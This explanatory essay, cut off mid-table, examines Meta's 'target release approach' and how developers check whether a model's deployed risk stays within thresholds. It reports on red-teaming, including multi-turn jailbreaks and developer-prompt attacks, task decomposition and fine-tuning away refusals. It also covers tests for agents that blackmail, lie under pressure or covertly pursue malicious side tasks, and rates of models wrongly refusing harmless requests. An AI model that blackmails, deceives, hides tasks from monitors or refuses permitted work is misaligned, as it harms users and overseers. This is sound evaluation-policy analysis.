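# The target release approach: checking whether an AI model's risks stay within thresholds once it is deployed

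## What is being checked, and the terms it needs

A target release approach is an AI developer's plan for who will get a model, what tools will be attached to it, and what safeguards will be in place. The term comes from Meta's published rules for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Under those rules, Meta tries to determine before a release whether the risk from a model will stay within a set limit once the model is released as planned. Other developers make similar checks under other names.

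A company might consider two plans for releasing the same language model. Under the first, it puts the model into a consumer chat app, where the model can answer questions but cannot run programs or browse the web. Every message passes through the company's servers, where filters can block it, and the company can close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Under the second, the company publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model on their own machines, connect it to whatever software they like and train it further. The company sees none of this and cannot take the weights back.

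Now suppose (the figures are invented) that testers send the model 100 requests for help with a cyberattack and it refuses 95. This is useful but incomplete evidence about the app, since filters may catch some of the other five and a determined user may find wordings that the testers missed. It is very weak evidence about the downloadable weights, because someone who has them can train the model to stop refusing. Suppose the testers also measure ability by giving the model a tool for running code, and it completes half of a set of hacking exercises. That result probably overstates what people could do in an app without tools, and it may understate what they could do with the weights after a few weeks of further training. Both scores may be accurate and still not be enough to judge the risk of at least one of the company's two plans.

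Companies do choose the release approach separately from the model. Meta released version 1.3 of its Muse Spark model without having decided whether to publish the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October 2026, it published the weights of a model in that family, which it had given additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

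### The sentence in Meta's framework

In section 4.2 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1, which took effect on 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) explains that it designs its evaluations to account for a model's deployment context. This includes assessing "whether risks will remain within defined thresholds once a model is ...". The second version of the document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, keeps the sentence but changes its ending to "target deployment or release approach".

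"Approach" goes with "deployed or released" and means how the model is made available, such as inside an app, to a few partners or as a download, rather than a method of testing. Neither version of the framework defines the whole phrase. But the 2025 glossary defines "release" as the different ways Meta may deploy, release or give access to its models, and the same text lists the release approach among the things that shape Meta's choice of safeguards. In 2026 the glossary entry changed from "release" to "deployment", which probably explains the longer wording.

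The check is a forecast, because it uses tests run before release to support a claim about risk afterwards. The tests therefore need to approximate the conditions after release. Meta, for example, prepares the version it tests by considering the tools and scaffolding that people could use to make the model more capable. (A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps.) Meta limits this to tools in the "current ecosystem". That is a sensible place to start but also a weakness, since people will keep using the model as the tools improve.

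A forecast for one release plan does not carry over to another. Meta has committed to updating its published risk report if it deploys a model with more affordances (things users can do with it), such as when it moves from closed deployment to open release.

### The basic terms

The *bare model* is the trained model alone, without the tools, filters, monitoring and access rules of a product. The *deployed system* is the model together with the tools, safeguards and access rules that users will meet. Testing the bare model is like measuring how corrosive a drain cleaner is in a dish, whereas shoppers buy it in a bottle with a cap and a label, perhaps after an age check. Additions to the model can raise risk as well as lower it. A spray nozzle makes the cleaner handier but also lets it reach somebody's eyes, and a tool for running code can likewise make a model both more useful and more dangerous.

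A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers risk, such as the child-resistant cap on the bottle. For a model, it might be refusal training, a filter, an account ban or a limit on who gets access. Meta calls this a "mitigation".

A *threat scenario* describes a course of events through which a model could help bring about a catastrophic outcome. A household equivalent is a toddler opening the cupboard under the sink, unscrewing the bottle and drinking from it. Such detail makes testing possible. A manufacturer can fill bottles with water, hand them to small children and count how many get the cap off. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI is used for fraud on a very large scale. It automates work such as picking victims, writing the messages, slowly winning trust and moving the money, for much less money or time than criminals would need without the most advanced models.

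In 2025, Meta defined threat scenarios as descriptions of how different threat actors might achieve a catastrophic outcome. Its 2026 definition covers real-world events and includes human threat actors only where relevant. It also lists the deployment context as one element, so the scenario now includes how the model is released.

*Baseline risk* is the risk of a planned deployment before safeguards, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For a cleaner sold in supermarkets, baseline risk is the risk to toddlers when the bottle has an ordinary screw cap, and residual risk is the risk when it has a child-resistant cap. Baseline risk depends on the deployment plan. If the manufacturer sells the same screw-cap bottles only to plumbers, baseline risk is lower because fewer toddlers will come near one.

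Meta's 2026 text is not quite consistent on this point. In one place, the baseline assessment covers all "plausible development and deployment contexts"; in another, Meta evaluates the model with the scaffolding and tools available for the proposed deployment. A model that is fairly harmless in an app but dangerous as a download could be assessed differently under the two readings.

Last, a *risk threshold* is a defined level of risk that triggers predetermined measures when a model reaches it. The drain-cleaner company might decide to recall its product if there are more than two poisonings per million bottles. Meta's thresholds are graded levels without such a number: critical, high, and moderate or lower.

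### Kinds of release

Meta's 2025 framework has three types of release, and the 2026 version has five.

| Version | Type | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Closed deployment | Meta's staff, or users of Meta's products | Use of the model inside the company or through a product |
| 2025 | Limited release | A limited set of trusted external partners | Access to the model from outside the company |
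| 2025 | Full release | Outside researchers and developers | Pre-trained or fine-tuned versions for open research and development |
| 2026 | Internal deployment | Meta's personnel only | Use of the model inside the company |
| 2026 | Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted external parties | A final version of the model |
| 2026 | Controlled deployment | A small percentage of a product's users | The model in the product, before broad availability |
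| 2026 | Closed release | Users of Meta's products generally | The model in the products, without its weights |
| 2026 | Open release | Outside researchers and developers | The weights of pre-trained or fine-tuned versions |

(A fine-tuned version is one that has had further training for particular tasks or behaviour.)

The main change is that the old closed deployment category has been split up. In 2025 it covered both a research tool for a handful of employees and an assistant for everyone on WhatsApp, although far more people can misuse the second. Meta's duties also differ between the new categories. For each closed or open release of a frontier model, Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. The requirements are lighter for controlled deployments, such as a trial on a small share of users. If the model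 is reasonably likely to be more capable than its predecessors in the catastrophic risk areas, Meta makes a preliminary assessment first and includes the findings in the later report.

Even five labels are coarse, and none is specifically for an application programming interface (API), through which outside developers build a model into their own software while the weights stay with the company. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement of the second version, lists "controlled API access" next to open and closed models. Under the framework's rules for testing safeguards, Meta considers adversaries with API access for closed deployments. If the API lets customers fine-tune the model, Meta also considers adversaries who can change its behaviour through continued training, as it does for open weights. Two releases without public weights can therefore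 call for quite different tests, depending on what each lets people do.

The type of release may matter much less for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta thinks this may be about as likely under any type of deployment, including a purely internal one. It expects catastrophes from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, to come mostly through hostile use of closed or open-weight deployments.

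### Where the idea came from

Researchers had set out most of this before Meta coined its phrase. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), a group that included people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that test results should feed into a "deployment risk assessment" of whether the model is safe to deploy at all and what guardrails the deployment would need. If the results were worrying, a developer could call off the deployment or adjust the plan. The paper has a table of nine variables to adjust, including the number of users, the tools the model can reach, how long a chain of actions it can take, whether users can fine-tune it, and how closely the provider monitors its outputs. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted evaluators to study models both with and without additions such as tools and output filters, and wanted developers to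 widen access gradually as evidence of safety built up.

They did not think a careful plan could make every model safe. In their view, a sufficiently capable model with poor alignment, which does not reliably behave as its developers intend, might pose extreme risk even in a small, restricted deployment. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it is misaligned. That is one reason to keep testing the bare model. A more practical reason is that plans can fail. A thief who copies the weights behind a chat app has the model without the app's filters, whatever the target release approach was.

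The language of thresholds entered company policy through the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies, including Meta, signed these voluntary commitments in May 2024. They agreed that their risk assessments should consider a model's capabilities, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their safeguards work. They also agreed to explain how they would "keep risks within defined thresholds", and to set out processes for proceeding with a model that reaches a threshold only if they judge that residual risk would stay below it. If no safeguard is enough, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Meta's 2025 sentence repeats the phrase about defined thresholds almost word for word, and Meta presents its framework as following from the commitments.

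Some companies had begun to publish such policies earlier, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All twelve policies contain safeguards for deployment, and nine contain conditions for halting a deployment plan. Only seven include a commitment to elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. This matters because a company that has underestimated what its model can do will also underestimate the risk of releasing it, however well it has described the release. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind.

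Meta's rules are still changing. In October 2026 Meta reported that it had evaluated its new open-weight model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release.

### The steps in order

Meta divides its process into three stages, which it calls anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. With the work after release added, a developer who makes the check goes through these steps:

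1. Describe the planned release and its threat scenarios, and set the release criterion, the condition that the release must meet (for example, residual risk no higher than "moderate").
2. Prepare the model with the tools and access that people will have, and measure the baseline risk.
3. Add the safeguards and attack them as a realistic adversary could under that release.
4. Judge the residual risk against the criterion, then release the model, change the plan or hold the model back.
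5. Monitor the model in use, and repeat the check when the model, its tools or the access to it changes.

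## Setting the limit a release must stay within

A release criterion has to connect something testers can measure with a catastrophe that has not happened. To do this, Meta names a catastrophic outcome, describes threat scenarios that could lead to it, lists the *enabling capabilities* a model would need for a scenario to work, grades the model against a threshold, and sets a required measure for each grade.

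Meta starts from outcomes because it expects them to change more slowly than the abilities of models do. An outcome has to pass four tests to get onto the list:

- It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the path.
- It must be catastrophic, with large, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It must be "net new", so that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI.
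- Its effects must be immediate or beyond remedy.

These tests exclude catastrophic harms that unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. Meta acknowledges that such harms exist and handles them under other company processes. A release can therefore meet the criterion and still do serious harm that the criterion does not cover.

### One fraud scenario, from outcome to measure

The outcome in Meta's fraud case is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" through scams, fraud and extortion. Meta gives no figure for "significant".

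The threat scenario is the automated scam operation described earlier. One example is "pig butchering", in which criminals befriend a victim online over weeks and then persuade the victim to put their savings into a sham investment.

Meta then gives two examples of enabling capabilities. One is moving stolen money through chains of crypto wallets, payment accounts and bank accounts while adapting to anti-money-laundering checks. The other is creating and running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with little human help. Meta chose these because scam centres now do much of this work by hand, which limits how many people they can defraud.

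To set the threshold, Meta and outside experts study current fraud and look for the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove. For each bottleneck, Meta builds a test of the model in the relevant type of deployment and decides what score would make the model high risk. Meta has not published these scores for fraud, but it has for some hacking tests. In those tests, a model that solves fewer than 75% of simple exercises in every category, with ten tries at each, rates no higher than "moderate".

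The model's risk grade determines what Meta must do. If the model is high risk, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that it has tested and that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

How a model is released matters most when its risk is near the threshold. In a chat app without tools, a model can write a scammer's messages but cannot open accounts or move money. The same model might do both if it is connected to a browser and payment software. Meta grades fraud risk "for a given deployment scenario", so it could rate the same model's risk as moderate in the app and high through an API.

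Testing each bottleneck separately can miss the combined effect of smaller improvements. A model that makes five parts of a scam somewhat cheaper might help a criminal as much as one that fully automates a single part, yet it could stay below the threshold on all five tests. Meta combines its assessments across scenarios into an overall grade but does not explain how.

### Three grades and their revision

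The grades changed considerably between the two versions of the framework. In the table, "uplift" means how much having the model increases what someone can do.

| Grade | Meaning in February 2025 | Measure in 2025 | Meaning in April 2026 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Relevant abilities, but the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |
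| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out any scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot remove the risk | Develop with mitigations |

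The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" tightens the rule. In 2025, Meta considered a model critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that could run a scam centre. A gang that lost access to one could switch to the other, so neither model would be critical under that definition. In 2026, Meta requires only that the model be "a material factor" in the outcome, and both models could meet that test.

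The effect is smaller than it first appears, because the 2025 grade of "high" required only significant uplift, not uniqueness, and "uniquely enable" remains in 2026 as one of the two routes to a critical grade.

Meta also changed the baseline it compares a model with. In 2025, an outcome was new if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources", which by then included other companies' AI. Each new model on the market could therefore make the next one look less dangerous. The 2026 baseline is a world without general-purpose AI, so new releases don't change it. But Meta still defines an uplift study as one whose control group may use existing AI models. Such a study might find little uplift because the control group already had a model nearly as good. Meta does not explain how it would reconcile the two comparisons.

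Several of Meta's scenarios also became easier to meet. In 2025, the corporate break-in scenario required a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, and the fraud scenario required end-to-end automation. Now the network needs only the security typical of its kind, and automating parts of the scam may be enough. Meta has added loss of control to its list of risks. These changes make a high or critical grade more likely.

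The measures, by contrast, became less strict. Under the 2025 rule, Meta would pause development of a critical model while it investigated, limit access to a small number of experts, and resume only once it had found adequate safeguards. The 2026 table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", and it includes heightened access controls but doesn't limit access to a small group. In the accompanying text, which is stricter than the table, Meta promises to continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

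For high-risk models, the new wording is partly a clarification. In 2025, Meta already planned to reduce high risks to moderate, and it could release a moderate-risk model. But it also said it would not release a high-risk model externally. In 2026, the grade describes baseline risk, and the release decision depends on residual risk. Safeguards therefore matter far more, because Meta can now publicly release a model that it believes could contribute to a catastrophe, as long as it judges that the safeguards will hold.

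The 2026 version of Meta's framework removes a step that had created a loophole. Under the 2025 process, if a model could carry out a scenario, Meta would look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and grade the model again, and the model could drop from critical to high. This may be reasonable where the barrier is real, but it let the company change the limit after seeing the result.

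Overall, Meta has made its warnings easier to trigger and their consequences less drastic.

### The published pass marks

The 2026 version also contains a few numbers, which Meta describes as illustrative.

| Test | What it measures | Pass mark | When Meta applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | How often a model refuses, or answers safely, when asked for information that could support work on biological weapons | At least 80% safe responses, and at least 40% under adversarial attack | Before external deployment of a model whose baseline risk is above moderate |
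| MASK | Whether a model stays honest when it is under pressure to lie | At least 40% | Once a model reaches certain capability checkpoints |
| Agentic Misalignment | How often a model working as an agent takes harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated workplaces | At most 50% | Once a model reaches certain capability checkpoints |

BioTIER measures the effect of safeguards, so its scores are relevant to residual risk. MASK and Agentic Misalignment measure *propensity*, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They apply only when the model is capable enough for bad tendencies to matter. One checkpoint for this capability is completing most software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is carrying out a malicious task alongside the user's task so well that nobody would see any sign of it without a monitor.

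These thresholds are lenient. A model could take the harmful action in half of the Agentic Misalignment trials and still pass. The BioTIER pass marks of 80% and 40% allow unsafe answers to one in five plain requests and three in five requests under attack. Meta may raise these marks where a model's abilities or its deployment increase the risk, but it does not explain why it chose them.

The 40% threshold is also ambiguous. Meta requires at least 40% of responses to be safe "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection. Suppose there are 100 questions and five methods of attack. If the rule applies to each method separately, each may produce up to 60 unsafe answers, and someone who tries all five might get an unsafe answer to every question. The rule is much stricter if the model must answer the same 40 questions safely under all five methods.

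Meta decides whether to release a model by weighing the model's propensity results together with capability tests and other evidence in what it calls a "holistic assessment", so an outsider who knew every score still could not work out the decision.

### How other developers and the EU set the limit

Meta's rule limits both capability and residual risk. Capability largely determines a model's grade, while the decision on whether it can be released depends on residual risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had broadly similar rules in 2025, judging by the comparison of twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out for the organisation SaferAI.

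OpenAI used two capability grades, high and critical. Its safeguards against misuse aimed to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted users. An internal advisory group reviewed the capabilities and the risk left after safeguards, but company leaders made the final decision and could accept that risk. OpenAI committed to halting further development if a model reached the critical grade.

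In its May 2025 rules, Anthropic tied its safeguards to a series of safety levels. The third level required that people with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. This limit on residual risk is fairly clear, although the increase was measured relative to other available tools. Anthropic had not written an equivalent condition for the fourth level. In February 2026, it replaced these rules with a version that, as Stelling and colleagues note, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and came with an extensive public explanation.

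Google DeepMind mostly used a single "critical capability level" for each risk. Its policy provided for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular deployment. The company set no explicit acceptance criteria for the misalignment levels because it regarded those levels as exploratory.

All three companies allowed themselves to consider what competitors were doing. Anthropic, for instance, reasoned that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own release would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across all companies this way, since one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the opposing view that fixed limits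 could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points seem right, which is an argument for having someone other than the companies set the baseline.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to set a limit on risk but lets them choose where it lies. Developers can sign the Code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define their own measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on capabilities and, if they choose, propensities or estimates of risk. They also write their own acceptance criteria, and may proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for error. The rule thus covers both capability and residual risk, as Meta's does.

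### Whether to put a number on the risk itself

None of these rules limits risk as aircraft engineers understand it, which is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Some companies do quantify the severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's figure for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated how probable such an event could be before it would hold a model back.

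Other industries state their risk limits as numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

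Here is how such a limit might work for the fraud scenario, with invented figures. A company decides that a release may add no more than $100 million a year to expected fraud losses. It estimates the addition as

extra loss = number of gangs × chance that the model lets a gang expand × extra loss per gang.

The company counts 50 gangs, each of which could steal an extra $20 million a year. If it releases the model in an app with good monitoring, it estimates a 2% chance that each gang will do so. The expected loss is then 50 × 0.02 × $20 million = $20 million a year, which is within the limit. If it publishes the weights, it estimates a 30% chance, and the expected loss rises to $300 million a year, which is over the limit.

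Someone choosing between release plans wants this kind of answer, but it depends on the 2% estimate being right. If the true chance were 12%, the app would also break the limit, adding $120 million in losses, and no laboratory test can easily tell 2% from 12%.

Koessler and colleagues give three arguments for numerical risk limits despite this. Such a limit applies to the harm that society cares about, whereas a capability is only a proxy for it, since a dangerous skill may do little damage if the people who would abuse it cannot get the model. Companies can also express different risks in the same units, which helps them avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Finally, a company that sets its limit in advance has less room to call a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate.

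Koessler and colleagues' main argument against basing the limit on risk estimates is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and rare disasters are hard to predict in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models and how people use them, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to guess low, and the calculation then makes its guess look more precise than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate stages of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall result.

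Setting a numerical limit still requires moral judgement. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. It also matters whether a limit covers each hazard separately or all of them together. American rocket-launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Meta's 2026 framework has twelve threat scenarios, and a model just under the limit on each might pose a considerable total risk.

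In 2025, Meta relied on expert judgement because, it said, the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts would assess the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the conclusion. The 2026 version omits this explanation, but its new pass marks are test scores and still do not measure uplift. Nobody knows how many more successful attacks would follow from a BioTIER score of 79% than from one of 81%.

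Meta was probably right that precise measures did not exist, but that is not a reason for a company to publish no numbers. In their assessment of Meta's framework, Stelling and colleagues argue that Meta should publish the tests and thresholds it currently uses, even if these are only cautious estimates. Outsiders could then see whether the company had moved a threshold after a model crossed it.

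Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first states how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses that map to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too great. Day to day, the company would rely mainly on this capability limit, which is easier to test. Risk estimates would inform its decisions but not determine them, and would be given more weight as they improved. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators, rather than companies, have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. The compromise seems the best of the available options because it requires a company to state what its capability limit is for, without relying on risk estimates more than their accuracy justifies.

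### How Meta's limits scored, and what the revision fixed

Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta's 2025 framework came fourth with 21%. A policy that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

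The ratings cover companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a policy contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good.

Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to avoid, the highest mark of any company. It scored 50% for describing in words the capabilities that would signal danger, and zero for putting numbers on them. It did worst on safeguards, with 10% for describing how effective they had to be and zero for doing so in numbers, though no company scored above 10% on the numerical measure. Stelling and colleagues complained that Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

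Stelling and colleagues quote Meta's sentence about the "target release approach", together with its promise to account for available tools and scaffolding, as evidence on two criteria. They gave Meta 50% for matching the efforts real adversaries would make to draw out a model's abilities, and asked for a list of the methods and a justification of them. They gave 25% for allowing for improvements to a model after training, because Meta mentioned the issue without explaining how it would take it into account.

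They also criticised "uniquely enable" for defining risk relative to what already existed instead of by absolute harm. The 2026 version largely answers this. The 2025 text oddly promised to test the robustness of safeguards only for models that Meta was not considering for external release, but Meta now applies such tests to its frontier models generally. It has also named the executives responsible for decisions. Meta says it has not yet set limits for nuclear and radiological risks because the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is access to materials, rather than expert information.

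Meta has only partly answered the complaint about "moderate". It now defines the grade as meaning that a model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and the BioTIER marks give some idea of what it expects from safeguards. But "substantially contribute" means being "a material factor", which is almost as unclear as "moderate" was.

Other criticisms still stand. Meta does not state what probability or amount of harm it would refuse to accept, and it sets no fixed schedule for repeating its tests. It involves outside experts "where appropriate" but does not require anyone independent to confirm that a release meets the limit. The revision may also have weakened Meta's policy on halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 framework 50% for that policy, a mark that only three other companies matched, and singled out its clear commitment to stop if safeguards failed.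 Meta has since replaced "stop" with "develop with mitigations", and its change log records the change without giving a reason.

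## Testing the model as it will be released, not only the bare model

Once a developer has set a risk limit, it has to find out whether the model would exceed that limit under the planned release. Testing only the bare model can underestimate the risk, because it leaves out users' tools and effort, or overestimate it, because it leaves out the product's safeguards.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a test can miss when testers try less hard than an attacker would. They let an imagined attacker use a small amount of computing power, equal to eight hours on one H100 AI chip, to improve an AI agent without outside help. The agent attempted capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Its score rose by more than 40% relative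 to where it started, so an agent that had solved 50 exercises would now solve more than 70.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an example of how testing only the bare model can overstate risk. Meta had an automated attacker hold conversations of up to ten turns with the model behind its assistant, Meta AI, and try to talk it into helping with serious cyber misuse. On Poly-Guard Bench, a set of such requests, the attacker succeeded 11.2% of the time against the model alone and 6.9% of the time once Meta had added its system-level defences. The model alone already had refusal training, so the gap reflects only what the surrounding system added. On RedCode, which tests writing and running malicious code, multi-turn attacks succeeded 12% of the time with or without the added defences. A developer therefore can't estimate the released system's risk by subtracting a standard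 amount from the bare-model result.

Nor can it hope that the two errors will cancel out, since nothing makes them equal in size.

### Describing the release before testing it

Testers need a description of the release that is specific enough to build from. It should cover the kinds of variables Shevlane and colleagues listed, such as the users, the tools and any access to fine-tuning. It should also cover whether users can write the model's standing instructions, who is likely to misuse the model and what other obstacles they would face.

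Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests chosen to fit the planned release. Contemplating is a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several AI agents on one hard problem. Meta planned to offer it only as a text chat inside Meta AI, where users could not connect tools or fine-tune the model. Meta ran the tests on which longer reasoning could change the score, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, and left out those that needed tools. It also did not try malicious fine-tuning. It kept the product's own settings because they are the same for everyone and users cannot adjust them. These choices are reasonable for the release Meta described, but if Meta later let users connect a tool for running code, the omitted tests would become relevant.

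The description also determines which attackers to consider. Meta assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" with whatever access the release provides. When it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, it gave them control of the developer prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Meta tested this new route of attack. The model complied with none of 80 direct requests for forbidden hacking help. When Meta paired the same requests with developer prompts designed to break the model's refusals, the model alone complied with 5.7%, failures that a test designed for the chat app would have missed.

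The effort testers should make also depends on the attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of industry practice, recommends matching that effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically invest and the techniques they could obtain. A novice may rely on free tools and jailbreaks copied from the internet, while a well-funded group may be able to remove the model's restrictions. A developer who tests only for novices is making an assumption about who will attack the model, and should state it.

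Meta may take into account factors outside the model, such as the cost of an attack and the attacker's access to computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. Someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs the materials and a place to work, but a scammer needs little beyond a computer and some accounts. The same test score can therefore mean different levels of risk in biology and in fraud.

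Cost is the easiest of these barriers to measure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents by how much they spend as well as how often they succeed. An agent that breaks into a system once for every $10,000 spent is a smaller threat than one that does so for $10. Cost is also the barrier least likely to last, since the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly.

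People can also combine models. An attacker might divide a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, send the difficult ones to a strong model with good safeguards, and give the rest to a weaker model that refuses nothing. Meta says it may explore this kind of "task decomposition" but does not commit to doing so. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that tests of individual models usually miss this problem.

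### When one model goes into several products

Muse Spark 1.1 is available in Meta AI and through the API. Meta centred its assessment on the API, where developers can connect tools and build their own scaffolds, and treated the result as a "conservative upper bound" on the added risk from all the products. If an attacker can do everything through the API that they could do in the app, they should be at least as successful using the API. One demanding assessment can then cover several products, and any error should overstate the risk rather than understate it.

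The bound fails when another product has a feature that the tested one lacks. Meta released Contemplating, which coordinates agents, inside its app, so a test of the ordinary model through an API might not cover it. Outside developers could build something similar, though it might not be as good. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, Meta reported 93.7% for Contemplating in June 2026, while the newer Muse Spark 1.1, without that system, scored 88.0% in July. The comparison is rough because Meta let some models abstain on this test and scored only the questions they answered. Still, it suggests that a feature found only in an app can matter more than a model upgrade.

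The bound also applies to ability rather than residual risk. Suppose a company checks the identity of its API customers and monitors them closely, but lets anyone use its app anonymously. Dangerous help may be easier to get from the app, even if the app is less capable. The app may also reach many more people, and an ability that adds little to what each scammer can do could cause large losses if a million scammers have it. A test of the most capable product does not measure this effect of scale.

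### Which version to test

Developers usually test more than one version of a model, because testing a single version cannot show both what the model can do and what users will be able to get from it.

| Version | What it includes | What a test of it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model without system safeguards | The trained model, usually with refusal training, but no filters or monitoring | How does the model behave if the surrounding defences fail or a customer adds none? |
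| Helpful-only model | The model without refusal training or filters | What could someone do if the model never refused? |
| Deployed system | The model with the product's instructions, tools and safeguards | What can users actually get from the product? |

A helpful-only model is necessary because refusals count as failures on an ordinary capability test. A model that can explain how to grow a virus but refuses would get the same score as one that can't. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 report left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 out of its biology comparisons because the model refused too many of the questions.

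Meta defines "Muse Spark 1.1" as the "unmitigated" model without system-level guardrails, and has a separate name for the helpful-only version. But the section on hacking ability uses "Muse Spark 1.1" for the helpful-only model, and the section on cyber misuse uses it for the model with refusal training. A reader who compared the two sets of scores could conclude that one version was both highly capable and hard to misuse, although the scores come from different versions.

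Testing the deployed system shows how much the safeguards interfere with harmless use, as well as what they prevent. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026 for the first Muse Spark, the model alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests. In the Meta AI app, it refused 17.6% in the slower "Thinking" mode and 30.3% in the default mode. Such results go out of date quickly. Meta warns that the figures describe the product only around the time of launch because it often updates the system behind the app.

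Outside evaluators often have access only to the deployed system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the system's guardrails can hide the limit of the model's ability, and that caps on requests may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. If evaluators can also query a helpful-only model with the filters turned off, they can estimate the upper limit of its ability and how much protection the filters provide. However, a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage that danger with access controls and legal agreements.

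### The case for reporting both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results from before and after they apply safeguards, because either result alone can lead to the wrong decision. There are four possible combinations:

| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
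|---|---|---|
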